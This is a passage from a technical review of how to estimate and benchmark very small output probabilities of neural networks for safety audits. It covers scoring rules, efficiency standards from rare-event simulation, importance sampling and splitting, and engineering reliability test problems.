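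Yang and colleagues run a method many times on the same event and report its quantile log error, the number of orders of magnitude within which 95% of the estimates fall of the true probability, rather than an average over runs. They chose this measure because a limited number of runs may miss the rare, huge errors that dominate a mean squared error. Their own method, an importance sampler that alters the model's weights to make the event common, has an average quantile log error of 1.2 orders of magnitude on GPT-2 for events below 10⁻⁷, using 128 samples per estimate after training. However, the measure ignores the worst 5% of runs. A method that returns zero on 4% of its runs could still score well, although a user who runs it once has a 4% chance of getting an estimate of zero for a dangerous failure that can happen.

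### Choosing how much an underestimate should cost

Besides α, SPB loss has a second parameter for weighting errors, the rarity premium γ. It multiplies each target's loss by p^(−γ), so a target ten times rarer counts 10^γ times as much. Parulekar and Liu suggest ranges for four uses and try one setting from each when tuning GA-AMLS. The last three columns of the table show what those settings imply, ignoring the small shift ε. The forecaster in the final column considers 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ equally likely.

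| Use | Suggested ranges | Setting tried | Cost of ten times too low, relative to ten times too high | Weight of a target at 10⁻⁹, relative to 10⁻⁵ | Forecaster's best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral benchmarking | α = 1.5, γ = 0 | 1.5, 0 | 1 | 1 | 10⁻⁷ |
| Product safety oversight | α = 1.7–2.2, γ = 0 | 2, 0 | 4.8 | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Deep-tail stress testing | α = 1.5–2.5, γ = 0.5–1 | 2, 1 | 4.8 | 10,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
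| Catastrophic-risk audit | α = 3–6, γ = 1–2 | 4, 2 | 1,750 | 100 million | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

The stress-testing row is a surprise. Although the loss penalises underestimates more heavily, a forecaster who wants to minimise it should report 2 × 10⁻⁹, which is 5,000 times too low if p turns out to be 10⁻⁵. The rarity premium causes this by making the 10⁻⁹ case count far more than the 10⁻⁵ case. In general, the best report is

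E[p^(α−1−γ)] / E[p^(α−2−γ)]

which equals the mean when γ = α − 2. The audit setting meets this condition, and so would α = 2.5 with γ = 0.5 for stress testing. Other settings within the suggested ranges go wrong in the opposite direction. With α = 6 and γ = 1, a forecaster who is 99% sure that p is 10⁻⁹, and gives 10⁻⁵ the remaining 1%, should report 10⁻⁵, a hundred times the mean.

The premium also puts the most weight on the noisiest references. At γ = 2, the score depends almost entirely on targets near 10⁻⁹.

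Parulekar and Liu also show how to derive α from a stated cost ratio. The user picks the smallest error factor that matters and says how many times worse it is to underestimate by that factor than to overestimate by it. The user has to set a smallest factor because the ratio of the two losses approaches 1 as errors shrink, whatever the value of α. The ratio grows with the size of the error, so an α that meets the target at the smallest factor also meets it at larger ones. The ratio also increases with α, so a computer can find the right value by bisection.

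Penalizing underestimates at least five times as heavily as overestimates requires an α of about 2.0 if only errors of tenfold or more matter, and about 3.2 if twofold errors matter too. At 3.2, a tenfold underestimate is penalized about 200 times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate. No α in this family gives a ratio of five for errors of every size.

### Leaving the costs to the decision maker

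There is a case for keeping costs out of the estimate. Suppose the owner of a model expects ten million uses, would lose $1 million from each failure and would have to pay $1 million to withdraw the model. Withdrawal is worthwhile when the mean of p is above 10⁻⁷. For an owner who would lose $100 million from each failure, the threshold is 10⁻⁹. Both can use the same unadjusted estimate, because their thresholds already account for their costs. If the estimate includes an undisclosed safety factor of ten, both owners will withdraw some models that are worth keeping given their costs.

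A proper loss doesn't encourage this kind of inflation, but its asymmetry still affects comparisons between imperfect methods. QLD's upward bias helps it when the loss penalizes underestimates more heavily. A user of GA-AMLS could add a similar margin by multiplying its estimates by a constant factor, so comparing the raw estimates partly measures QLD's built-in margin. Scoring both methods before and after multiplying each one's estimates by its best constant factor would show how much of QLD's lead comes from its bias.

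Under this approach, an estimator would return a best estimate and an upper bound, and a benchmark would score them separately. A 95% upper bound should lie above the truth for about 95% of targets, and among bounds that meet this requirement, lower is better. Pinball loss, a standard score for quantiles, combines the two requirements. With the gap between the truth and the bound measured on a logarithmic scale, the loss is 0.95 times the gap when the truth is above the bound and 0.05 times the gap when it is below. This 19 to 1 ratio follows from the choice of 95%, not from a judgment of how bad a failure would be.

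A valid bound is hard to get in practice. For naive sampling, the rule of three provides one. Liu and colleagues prove that their estimates follow a normal distribution when the number of parallel replies is large, which would give an interval, but its width depends on how likely each partial reply is to end in the event, and that is hard to estimate from a run without hits. For activation methods, repeating the run doesn't help much either. Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS and QLD five times on each of 264 targets, and differences between runs never accounted for more than 1.2% of the variance in the logarithm of the error, with almost all the rest coming from differences between targets. An interval based on repeated runs would therefore be narrow and often far from the true probability. A realistic bound would have to be based on a method's past errors on targets with known probabilities,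 and, as with the affine fit, its user would have to assume that the method performs similarly on rarer targets.

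## Efficiency standards from rare-event simulation, and whether they apply to one fixed network

Anyone who tests an estimator on fairly common outputs and then uses it on rarer ones needs to know how its errors grow as the probability falls. Rare-event simulation has formal standards for this growth. They come from fields such as queueing, where an analyst can make an event as rare as they like, for instance by enlarging a waiting room so that it almost never fills up. A trained network and a target token have no similar setting to adjust, so it isn't obvious that the standards apply to them.

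### Three standards for a sequence of events

Let Y be the result of a single run: the weight of the hit in importance sampling, or zero for a miss. The final estimate is the average of n independent runs. Assume that Y is unbiased, so its mean E[Y] is p. The relative variance of one run, which is the square of its relative error, is

Var(Y)/p² = E[Y²]/p² − 1

Averaging n runs divides the relative variance by n, so a relative error of 10% takes 100v runs, where v is the relative variance of one run.

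*Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation*, by L'Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues, considers a sequence of events whose probabilities go to zero, with an estimator Y for each. It defines three standards for how E[Y²] should behave along the sequence.

| Standard | Condition as p → 0 | Runs needed for a fixed relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic efficiency | ln E[Y²] / ln p → 2 | Grow more slowly than any power of 1/p |
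| Bounded relative error | E[Y²]/p² stays below a fixed limit | Stay below a fixed limit |
| Vanishing relative error | E[Y²]/p² → 1 | Fall until one run is enough |

Each standard implies the ones above it, as *Efficient simulation for dependent rare events with applications to extremes* (2016) notes. The 2 in the first row is the best possible value, because E[Y²] is always at least p². Logarithmic efficiency allows E[Y²]/p² to grow like the cube of ln(1/p), but not like p^(−0.01).

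Naive sampling fails all three standards. Y is always 0 or 1, so Y² = Y and E[Y²] = p. The ratio E[Y²]/p² is therefore 1/p, which grows without limit as p approaches 0, and the ratio of logarithms is 1 at every p.

Vanishing relative error is hard to achieve. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation* (2026) notes that estimators for light-tailed distributions, such as the normal, seldom have it. L'Ecuyer and colleagues prove that a method with this property must approach the perfect sampler, which draws only inputs that trigger the event, in proportion to their original probabilities. Every run of that sampler returns exactly p, but building it requires already knowing p.

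### A normal variable above 6

A standard normal variable Z exceeds 6 with probability 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, close to the bottom of Wu and Hilton's range. Importance sampling can estimate this probability by drawing X from a normal distribution with the same spread but centred on 6, so that about half the draws exceed 6 and count as hits. A hit at x is weighted by the original density divided by the sampling density, which is e^(18 − 6x). The weight is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ at 6 and 3.8 × 10⁻¹¹ at 7. The estimator's variance comes from this variation in the weights and from the misses, which count as zero.

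For a general threshold t, with the sampler centred on t and φ standing for the bell curve,

E[Y²] = ∫ from t to ∞ of φ(x)²/φ(x − t) dx = e^(t²) × Pr[Z > 2t]

At t = 6, the second moment is 4.3 × 10¹⁵ times 1.8 × 10⁻³³, or 7.7 × 10⁻¹⁸. Dividing by p² gives 7.9, and subtracting 1 gives a relative variance of 6.9 for one run. Reaching a relative error of 10% therefore takes about 700 runs, compared with 10¹¹ for naive sampling.

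| Threshold t | p | Relative variance of one run | Runs for 10% error | Same, naive sampling | ln E[Y²] / ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 3.4 | 340 | 7.4 × 10⁴ | 1.78 |
| 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 | 450 | 3.2 × 10⁶ | 1.84 |
| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.7 | 570 | 3.5 × 10⁸ | 1.87 |
| 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.9 | 690 | 1.0 × 10¹¹ | 1.90 |
| 10 | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 11.7 | 1,170 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.95 |

For large t, the ratio E[Y²]/p² is close to 1.25t. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) state in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that the ratio grows in proportion to the threshold. This growth rules out bounded relative error. But t grows only like the square root of ln(1/p), so the method is logarithmically efficient. The last column approaches 2 very slowly, so the value of 1.90 at t = 6 is not enough to identify the limit.

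### Splitting with perfect draws

The variance of idealised splitting is just as easy to work out. The method keeps N inputs. At each step, it replaces the lowest-scoring input with a fresh random draw from all inputs that score higher. Each step multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/N, so if all N inputs trigger the event after J steps, the estimate is (1 − 1/N)^J.

To find the distribution of J, relabel each score as −ln of the probability of exceeding it. On this scale, and assuming no ties, the scores of random inputs follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. The lowest of the N scores rises by 1/N per step on average, and the event begins at −ln p. J therefore has a Poisson distribution with mean −N ln p. The average estimate is then exactly p, and the average squared estimate is p² × p^(−1/N), which gives

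relative variance = p^(−1/N) − 1 ≈ −ln(p)/N

At p = 10⁻⁹, −ln p is 20.7, so a relative error of 10% takes about 2,070 inputs. The procedure replaces inputs about 43,000 times and makes 45,000 draws in all. That would fit Wu and Hilton's budget if each draw required one model call.

In practice each draw takes more computation, because the sampler has to perturb a surviving input repeatedly until it has little in common with the original. Arief and colleagues knew of no proof that splitting stays efficient with such imperfect draws. They call even the ideal version only "almost" asymptotically optimal, where "asymptotically optimal" is another name for logarithmically efficient. This is consistent with the formula, which gives a ratio of logarithms of 2 − 1/N for a fixed N. Efficiency requires a ratio of 2 in the limit, so N has to grow as the event gets rarer, though it can grow very slowly.

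The efficiency of splitting also depends on the choice of score. Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues show in *A large deviations perspective on the efficiency of multilevel splitting* that the intermediate thresholds must follow the most likely path to the event, and that splitting often falls short of logarithmic efficiency even when they do. For a network, the obvious score is the logit margin (the target's logit minus the highest other logit), but inputs that come close to producing "tree" may have little in common with those that produce it.

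### Where variance is a poor guide

In the normal example, the event can happen in only one way. *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities* (Glasserman and Wang, 1997) applies the textbook choice of sampling distribution to events that can happen in several ways. In some of its examples the variance grows as the event gets rarer, and in others it is infinite. Most outputs of a language model can presumably also arise in several ways.

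Suppose the event is that Z is above 6 or below −6, and the sampler is still centred on 6. A draw falls below −6 with probability 2 × 10⁻³³, so a run of 700 draws misses that half of the event. The estimate is then about half the true probability, but the error calculated from the spread of the observed weights is only 10%. The estimator is still unbiased, because the extremely rare draws below −6 have enormous weights that make up the difference on average. Arief and colleagues prove that such hidden underestimates occur with high probability in a family of similar examples.

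If the second region starts at −12 instead, it contributes almost nothing to p, so missing it does no harm. The relative variance is still extremely large, however.

| Event | Relative variance of one run | Typical estimate from 700 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Z above 6 | 6.9 | Close to p |
| Z above 6 or below −12 | 4 × 10²⁴ | Close to p |
| Z above 6 or below −6 | 6 × 10³² | Half of p |

Bai and colleagues object to variance standards because of cases like the second row. In one experiment, they estimated the probability that a random walk rises above a given level within ten steps, which was about 9 × 10⁻⁸. With 10,000 samples, a sampler aimed only at the most likely way to cross the level gave 9.15 × 10⁻⁸, with a 95% interval of ±0.52 × 10⁻⁸, even though it provably fails logarithmic efficiency. A sampler covering all ten ways gave a wider interval, 9.23 × 10⁻⁸ ± 1.12 × 10⁻⁸.

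Bai and colleagues found the same with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They estimated the probability that random noise added to a correctly classified image changes the network's answer. After a week, their search had found 100 of the regions of noise that a standard efficient sampler would have to cover, and they stopped it there. Samplers covering one to 41 regions gave nearly identical estimates, which agreed with naive sampling where it was feasible. They still recommend the variance standards as safer when finding every region is practical.

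Reducing the variance doesn't necessarily improve a typical run either. In the third row of the table, drawing half the samples from the original distribution cuts the relative variance from 6 × 10³² to about 5 × 10⁸, but 700 draws would still almost certainly miss the region below −6. Centring half the draws on −6 brings the relative variance back to 6.9 and gives the right answer, but this requires knowing that the region exists.

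### One network gives one number

A fixed network, input distribution and target determine a single probability p. Because p does not tend to zero, the three standards have no content as stated. *A General Framework for Importance Sampling with Markov Random Walks* (2023) makes the general point that logarithmic efficiency is meaningful only for a sequence of events whose probabilities tend to zero.

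Specialists know that the sequence is often artificial. *Uniformly Efficient Importance Sampling for the Tail Distribution of Sums* (Glasserman and Juneja, 2008) describes embedding the probability of interest in a sequence of shrinking probabilities as a way to demonstrate a method. But the same probability belongs to many sequences, and whether an estimator counts as efficient can depend on which one the researcher picks. In the normal example, the centre of the sampler moved up with the threshold. If it stays at 6 instead, the relative variance is 86 at a threshold of 8 and 47,000 at a threshold of 10. Glasserman and Juneja prove that a mismatch of this kind makes the relative variance of their estimators grow exponentially. At a threshold of 6, both sequences contain the same estimator of the same probability, but only the sequence with the moving centre is logarithmically efficient.

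For a network, the most natural sequence of increasingly rare events comes from raising a threshold on the output. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, do this for piecewise-linear networks with normally distributed inputs. They search for every region of inputs that the sampler has to cover, and prove that the method is logarithmically efficient as the threshold rises. The proof requires that the output can exceed any threshold with positive probability. A random forest can't meet this condition, because it can only output averages of finitely many stored values. Their first experiment uses a random forest, and there they keep the threshold fixed and shrink the variance of the inputs instead.

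Language models have the same difficulty. Wu and Hilton's inputs are token strings of fixed length, so there are finitely many, and one has the largest logit margin. The probability of exceeding that margin is exactly zero, so the sequence ends there, though it may reach very small probabilities first. With 25 positions and 1,000 equally likely tokens for each, a single string has a probability of 10⁻⁷⁵, and a sequence extending to probabilities that small could in principle show a clear trend.

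A more practical problem is that the trend may not be regular. In the normal example, every threshold resembles the one before, with most hits just above it. In a network, ordinary phrases might produce "tree" by a small margin, while a few strange, repetitive strings might produce it by a large one. A sampler that works well for the phrases could miss the strings. High-margin events also aren't the ones an auditor cares about, since the model outputs "tree" whenever the margin is positive.

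Negative margins are more useful. An auditor can choose a margin at which "tree" comes close to winning on one input in a thousand, check the estimator there against naive sampling, and then raise the margin towards zero. This doesn't prove that the estimator is accurate at zero, but it tests the method on the same network, inputs and target.

Another option is to order different targets by rarity and measure how the error grows. From p = 10⁻⁵ to p = 10⁻⁹, the relative variance of naive sampling grows by a factor of 10,000, while in the normal example it grows by about half over a similar range. A benchmark can easily show a difference that large, but it can't show whether a method is logarithmically efficient. A relative variance of (ln 1/p)⁷ meets that standard and one of p^(−0.45) doesn't, yet they grow by similar factors over this range (61 and 63). The first is also much larger, reaching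 1.6 × 10⁹ at p = 10⁻⁹, which is worse than naive sampling. Different tokens may also be rare for different reasons, so a trend across targets needn't hold for any one of them.

Widening the network doesn't produce a sequence of increasingly rare events either. Random networks (used in a contest discussed later) become more regular as they widen, but that alone doesn't make an output rarer. A wider version of a trained model is a different model with its own rare outputs.

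Changing the input distribution does give an endless sequence, even with finitely many inputs. Bai and colleagues' digit experiment does this by shrinking the noise. For text, one could start from a prompt that doesn't produce the target and give each token a small probability s of being replaced at random. If producing the target takes at least k replacements, p shrinks in proportion to s^k as s goes to zero.

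But a method can meet the standard on this sequence and still need too many runs to be useful. Suppose three tokens of the prompt can change, each replacement comes from 1,000 equally likely tokens, and only one combination of three new tokens produces "tree". Then p = (s/1000)³. An importance sampler that always replaces all three tokens hits the target once in a billion draws on average and gives each hit a weight of s³. Its relative variance is about 10⁹ for every s, so it has bounded relative error. Yet it needs 10¹¹ runs for a relative error of 10%, as many as naive sampling needs at p = 10⁻⁹.

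### QLD and the problem of bias

Wu and Hilton analyse QLD in a simple setting that does have a sequence. Suppose the two parts of the activation, a and b, are independent standard normal variables, and the model outputs the target when

αa + βb > t, with α² + β² = 1

The sum on the left is also a standard normal variable, so p is roughly e^(−t²/2). From n samples, the largest values of a and of b are both about √(2 ln n). QLD can combine the largest a with the largest b, so it begins to find hits when (α + β)√(2 ln n) reaches t. Solving for n gives

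n ≈ p^(−1/(α+β)²)

which matches Wu and Hilton's formula.

| How the target depends on a and b | Samples needed | At p = 10⁻⁵ | At p = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a alone | p^(−1) | 100,000 | 10⁹ |
| Twice as strongly on b as on a | p^(−5/9) | 600 | 100,000 |
| Equally on both | p^(−1/2) | 320 | 32,000 |

These are rough numbers of samples for getting an estimate above zero, and an accurate estimate would take more. Even in the best case, the number grows like a power of 1/p, which fails the standard of logarithmic efficiency. That failure doesn't matter to someone who only wants estimates down to p = 10⁻⁹, where the best case needs 32,000 samples and the benchmark's budget is 65,536. It would matter at p = 10⁻¹⁸, where the best case needs a billion.

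The calculation also leaves out QLD's bias, which arises because a and b aren't independent in a trained network. The three standards don't measure bias, because they assume that the average estimate is p. Without that assumption, an estimator that always returns 10p would have bounded relative error, since its E[Y²]/p² is 100 at every p.

One remedy is to replace the variance with the mean squared error, which includes the squared bias. *Efficient Estimation in the Tails of Gaussian Copulas* (2016) defines logarithmic efficiency this way, requiring the mean squared error divided by p^(2−ε) to go to zero as p does, for every positive ε. This definition is still too weak, because an estimator that always returns zero satisfies it. That estimator's mean squared error is p², and p² divided by p^(2−ε) is p^ε, which goes to zero. An estimator that always returns ten times the true probability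 also satisfies the definition.

### Standards that need no sequence

Bai and colleagues' starting requirement makes sense for a single probability. For a chosen accuracy δ and failure rate ε, the estimate q should satisfy

Pr[|q − p| > δp] ≤ ε

at the stated budget. Bias counts just as much as variance here. Variance is only one way of guaranteeing the requirement. By Chebyshev's inequality, a general bound on how often a variable strays far from its mean, it is enough for an unbiased method to use V/(εδ²) runs, where V is the relative variance of one run. In the normal example, 550 runs are enough to land within 50% of p at least 95% of the time. When V is enormous, as in the case with a second region below −12, the bound is useless even though the estimates are good.

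When a reference probability is available, a benchmark can count how often estimates from repeated runs fall within the chosen range instead of using the bound. This also avoids relying on a method's own variance estimate. L'Ecuyer and colleagues warn that the relative variance is often harder to estimate than the probability itself.

For safety work, Arief and colleagues relax the requirement so that it limits only underestimates. The estimate may fall more than a fraction δ below p with probability at most ε, and the number of runs may grow no faster than a power of ln(1/p). They meet this requirement by training a classifier that flags every dangerous input and some harmless ones, then estimating the probability that an input is flagged. Their guarantee that the classifier misses no dangerous input assumes that any input more extreme than a dangerous one is also dangerous. That is plausible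 for some driving scenarios, but token strings have no such order. The relaxed requirement also needs a separate measure of tightness, since an estimator that always returns 1 would satisfy it.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2018), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, give a more specific test for importance sampling. They show that in a fairly general setting the number of samples needed is about e^D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the sampling distribution is from the target distribution. For a rare event, the target is the original distribution restricted to inputs that trigger the event, so D is the average of ln(weight) over those inputs, minus ln p. Naive sampling gives every input a weight of 1, so D is −ln p and the formula gives 1/p samples, as it should.

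| Event, with the sampler centred on 6 | Relative variance of one run | e^D |
|---|---|---|
| Z above 6 | 6.9 | 6 |
| Z above 6 or below −12 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 6 |
| Z above 6 or below −6 | 6 × 10³² | 3 × 10¹⁶ |

Unlike the variance, e^D distinguishes the harmless omission from the serious one. In the last row, e^D is still too low because a single draw below −6 takes about 6 × 10³² attempts. The formula is most accurate when the triggering inputs have similar weights, but here the weights fall into two very different groups.

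A benchmark on small networks could estimate D from the inputs that hit the target during the large reference run. Each input's weight under ITGIS is easy to calculate, and a group of hits with very large weights would reveal a region that ITGIS undersamples. A target with p = 10⁻⁵ has about 43,000 hits in Wu and Hilton's 2³² samples, enough for this check. At 10⁻⁹ there are only about four, which could easily include none from an undersampled region.

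## Test problems with exactly known failure probabilities

Four hits are too few to check an estimator closely. One solution is to use test problems whose probabilities can be derived mathematically. Structural engineers have used such problems for decades, because they need to know how likely a structure is to fail when its loads and material strengths are random. They describe failure with a performance function g of the random inputs, which is positive when the structure holds and zero or negative when it fails. For the running example, g could be the logit margin of "tree" with its sign reversed.

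### The linear problem

The inputs are n independent standard normal variables, and failure occurs when their sum exceeds β√n. The sum has variance n, so dividing it by √n gives a standard normal variable, and

p = Pr[(X₁ + … + Xₙ)/√n > β] = Φ(−β)

where Φ(−β) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −β. Engineers call β the reliability index. A β of 3.09 gives p = 10⁻³, 4.75 gives 10⁻⁶ and 6 gives 10⁻⁹.

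The failure probability doesn't depend on the dimension n, so a tester can vary dimension and rarity separately. JuliaUQ's *High dimensional Subset simulation*, a software benchmark, does this. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Methods for Subset Simulation in Reliability Analysis* (2017) fixes β at 4 and raises n from 10 to 1,000, which makes little difference to any of the samplers it compares. These samplers are all versions of subset simulation, the engineers' name for a common form of splitting.

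The most obvious sampler, which perturbs every coordinate at once, fails in high dimensions. With n = 100, adding a standard normal step to each coordinate typically raises the point's squared distance from the origin from 100 to 200. The new point is then about e⁵⁰ times less probable than the old one, so the sampler rejects almost every move. *MCMC algorithms for Subset Simulation* (Papaioannou, Betz and colleagues, 2015) compared four samplers designed to avoid this, using 500 runs per setting and target probabilities of 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴. One sampler gave biased estimates, and the bias grew as the dimension rose and as the target probability fell. In low dimensions its estimates varied less than those of two of the others, so a test of variance alone would have ranked it above those two. Averaging many runs makes such a bias visible because it reduces the random error. If single runs have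 a relative random error of 30%, the average of 500 runs has a relative random error of only 1.3%.

The linear problem is also easy because only one direction matters and the gradient points that way everywhere. It would be even easier for activation extrapolation, because the score is exactly normal, as GLD assumes. With 65,536 samples, GLD would estimate a probability of 10⁻⁹ with a relative error of about 10%. A method that fails the linear problem probably has a basic fault, but passing is weak evidence that a method will perform well on a trained network.

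### Error multiplied by the square root of calls

Engineers usually measure cost in calls to the performance function, because one call can be a long structural simulation that dwarfs all the other computation. They measure error by the coefficient of variation, δ, which is the standard deviation of the estimates divided by their mean. For an unbiased method this is the relative error. It normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of calls, so the product

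Δ = δ√N

is roughly the same at any budget. This is the unit coefficient of variation, and lower is better. A method needs 100Δ² calls to reach a relative error of 10%.

For naive sampling, Δ is about 1/√p. For subset simulation, *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011) gives a formula for the error. With stages that each keep a tenth of the samples, it becomes

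Δ ≈ 1.30 × ln(1/p) × √(1 + γ)

where γ measures how strongly successive samples within a stage resemble each other. The table applies this to the linear problem, with γ = 0 for independent samples and γ = 3 as an example of correlated ones. The last column is for importance sampling centred on the nearest point of failure, as in the earlier normal example.

| p | Naive sampling | Splitting, γ = 0 | Splitting, γ = 3 | Importance sampling |
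|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 32 | 9 | 18 | 1.9 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 18 | 36 | 2.3 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 31,600 | 27 | 54 | 2.6 |

Dividing by 256, the square root of 65,536, gives the relative error at Wu and Hilton's budget. At p = 10⁻⁹, this error is 21% for splitting with γ = 3 and 1% for importance sampling. The splitting figures are probably too low, because the formula treats the errors of different stages as independent, which Papaioannou and colleagues note usually understates the true variation.

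Like other measures of spread, the unit coefficient of variation does not detect bias. Dividing by the mean of the estimates makes this worse, because multiplying every estimate by a tenth leaves δ unchanged.

Engineers also often report the error in β instead of p, which makes large errors in p look small. *An active-learning algorithm that combines sparse polynomial chaos expansions and bootstrap* (2017) suggests that 5% accuracy in β is enough for engineering purposes. If β is 5% too low, the estimate of p is 1.7 times the true value at p = 10⁻³ and six times the true value at p = 10⁻⁹.

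### Several ways to fail

The best-known problem with more than one failure region is the four-branch series system, which the same 2017 paper traces to work by Waarts in 2000. It has two standard normal inputs, x₁ and x₂, and fails if any of four components fails. The usual formula looks complicated, but it simplifies in terms of s = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and d = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, which are also independent standard normal variables. The system fails when

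|s| ≥ 3 + 0.2d² or |d| ≥ k/2

with k usually 6 or 7. The first condition gives two regions with curved edges and the second gives two with straight edges. A one-dimensional integral then gives p to any precision. For k = 6 it gives 4.46 × 10⁻³, the value that *Rare event estimation using stochastic spectral embedding* (2021) obtained from ten million naive samples.

A method that finds only one failure region can be badly wrong. The first-order reliability method finds the failure point nearest the origin and treats the boundary there as flat. With k = 6, that point is at distance 3, so the estimate is Φ(−3), or 1.35 × 10⁻³. This is about 70% too low. *An efficient surrogate-aided importance sampling framework for reliability analysis* (2020) reports an error of 69.8%.

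*Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces* (2023) calls the problem easy because failure is usually so likely. *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) counts an input as a failure only if its performance function is below −4. This threshold makes the problem harder by lowering p to 5.596 × 10⁻⁹, but it also changes which regions matter.

| Version | p | Share in the curved regions | Share in the straight regions |
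|---|---|---|---|
| k = 6, threshold 0 | 4.46 × 10⁻³ | 39% | 61% |
| k = 7, threshold 0 | 2.22 × 10⁻³ | 79% | 21% |
| k = 6, threshold −4 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.02% | 99.98% |

In the rare version of the four-region problem, a method could miss both curved regions and still be almost exactly right, so an accurate estimate is no evidence that it found all four. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) tests a variant with p ≈ 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, on which an existing importance sampler found only two regions and the paper's new method found all four. The error from missing two regions depends on how much probability they contain, so a benchmark should list each region's share.

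The ranking of methods on the four-branch problem can also depend on the sample size. In *A direct Hamiltonian MCMC approach for reliability estimation* (2019), subset simulation had a lower coefficient of variation than one of the new Hamiltonian methods at a sample size of 1,000, but a higher one at 2,000. When the ranking of two methods reverses in this way, Δ cannot be constant for both.

*The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (Breitung, 2017) warns that subset simulation depends on assumptions about the failure region that aren't immediately obvious. The online collection *Reliability problems* (Black-box Reliability Challenge 2019) includes a function, credited to Breitung, that shows how wrong the method's estimates can be when those assumptions fail. The function has two standard normal inputs, and failure occurs when X₁ > 4 or X₂ > 5. The failure probability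 is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, and 99% of it comes from the first condition.

The performance function g, however, drops earlier along X₂ than along X₁. It falls to 0.3 by X₂ = 2 and then declines slowly to zero at X₂ = 5, whereas it is still 0.5 at X₁ = 3.5 and then drops to zero at X₁ = 4. Most inputs that look close to failure therefore have a high X₂. Suppose a splitting method takes 1,000 samples per stage and keeps the best tenth. By the time its threshold passes 0.3, on average only about one sample has an X₁ high enough to survive. If none does, the method will usually continue towards X₂ = 5 and return about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, which is 110 times too low. The logit margin of "tree" could mislead a splitting method in the same way.

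### Counting every state

The problems so far have continuous inputs, but text is discrete. Network reliability is a discrete test problem with an exact answer. The dodecahedron graph has 20 nodes and 30 links, three at each node. Each link breaks independently with probability u, and the system fails if the working links no longer connect two chosen nodes at opposite corners.

Thirty links have 2³⁰ possible states, about 1.07 billion, so a computer can check them all. Let c_k be the number of failing states with exactly k broken links. Then

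p(u) = Σ c_k × u^k × (1 − u)^(30−k)

where the sum runs from k = 0 to 30. A single enumeration gives the exact probability for every u, and hence for any degree of rarity. Disconnecting the two nodes takes at least three broken links, and the only ways to do it with three are to cut off one node or the other. For small u, p is therefore about 2u³, or 2 × 10⁻⁶ at u = 0.01 and 2 × 10⁻⁹ at u = 0.001. A method that discovers only one of the two cuts will give about half the true value.

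This problem suits the efficiency standards because u can go to zero while the graph stays the same. It also has no natural measure of how close the graph is to failure. The two nodes are either connected or not, so a splitting method has to construct an intermediate score.

### Two organised comparisons

Many results on these problems come from papers in which researchers introduce a method and also choose its settings and the methods they compare it with. Two projects set common problems for many methods.

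*Benchmark study on reliability estimation in higher dimensions of structural systems* (Schuëller and Pradlwarter, 2007) gives an overview of a comparison that began in 2004. An earlier conference version with the same title (2005) describes three problems with many random variables. They cover linear and nonlinear structures with uncertain materials, uncertain loads or both. One problem that the online collection credits to this benchmark has 225 variables, and every call requires a finite element analysis, a detailed numerical simulation of the structure.

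The high dimension was deliberate, because *A critical appraisal of reliability estimation procedures for high dimensions* (2004) had shown that methods that do well with few variables can become impractical with many, although some sampling methods remain practical.

Research groups entered their own methods. Au, Ching and Beck (2006), in *Application of subset simulation methods to reliability benchmark problems*, ran three variants of subset simulation, which Au and Beck had introduced in 2001, and found all three effective. Variants that exploited the structure of a problem were somewhat more efficient, but one of them worked only for systems whose behaviour is deterministic once the loads are known. Katafygiotis and Cheung (2007), in *Application of spherical subset simulation method and auxiliary domain method*, tested two methods they had recently proposed and found both efficient.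 These results show that the methods can handle many variables, but they are a weak basis for choosing between methods, since each group knew the problems and ran its own method.

The Dutch research organisation TNO designed its 2019 contest to address this weakness. Black-box Reliability Challenge 2019 criticises earlier comparisons in its *Introduction* for disclosing only final results and letting analysts explore the problems to an unrealistic degree. TNO therefore kept the performance functions on a server. Entrants submitted input values over the internet and received the value of g without seeing the formula.

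According to its *Challenge problems*, the Black-box Reliability Challenge 2019 had 27 hidden problems, with a limit of 10,000 calls on each. Sixteen had a single performance function. The other eleven were systems, for which the server also returned a value for each component, but not how the components combined. Three practice problems had no limit. Entrants had from late March to early December 2019, and TNO published the functions and reference answers afterwards.

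Using all 10,000 calls allowed, naive sampling would have a relative error below 20% on 11 of the 27 problems, which makes those easy. Ten others are hard, because it would find less than one failure on average. Only six of the listed probabilities are below 10⁻⁵, and the smallest is 1.46 × 10⁻⁷, so the contest barely covers the rarer half of Wu and Hilton's range.

The *Results* of the Black-box Reliability Challenge 2019 are plots comparing each submitted β, and the number of calls used to compute it, with the reference. The entrants are anonymous and there is no overall ranking, so a reader can see how widely the answers vary but not which methods to prefer. The organisers held a workshop in 2020 where entrants explained their algorithms. Rozsas and Slobbe (2019) ask for volunteers to run another round in *Repository and Black-box reliability challenge 2019*.

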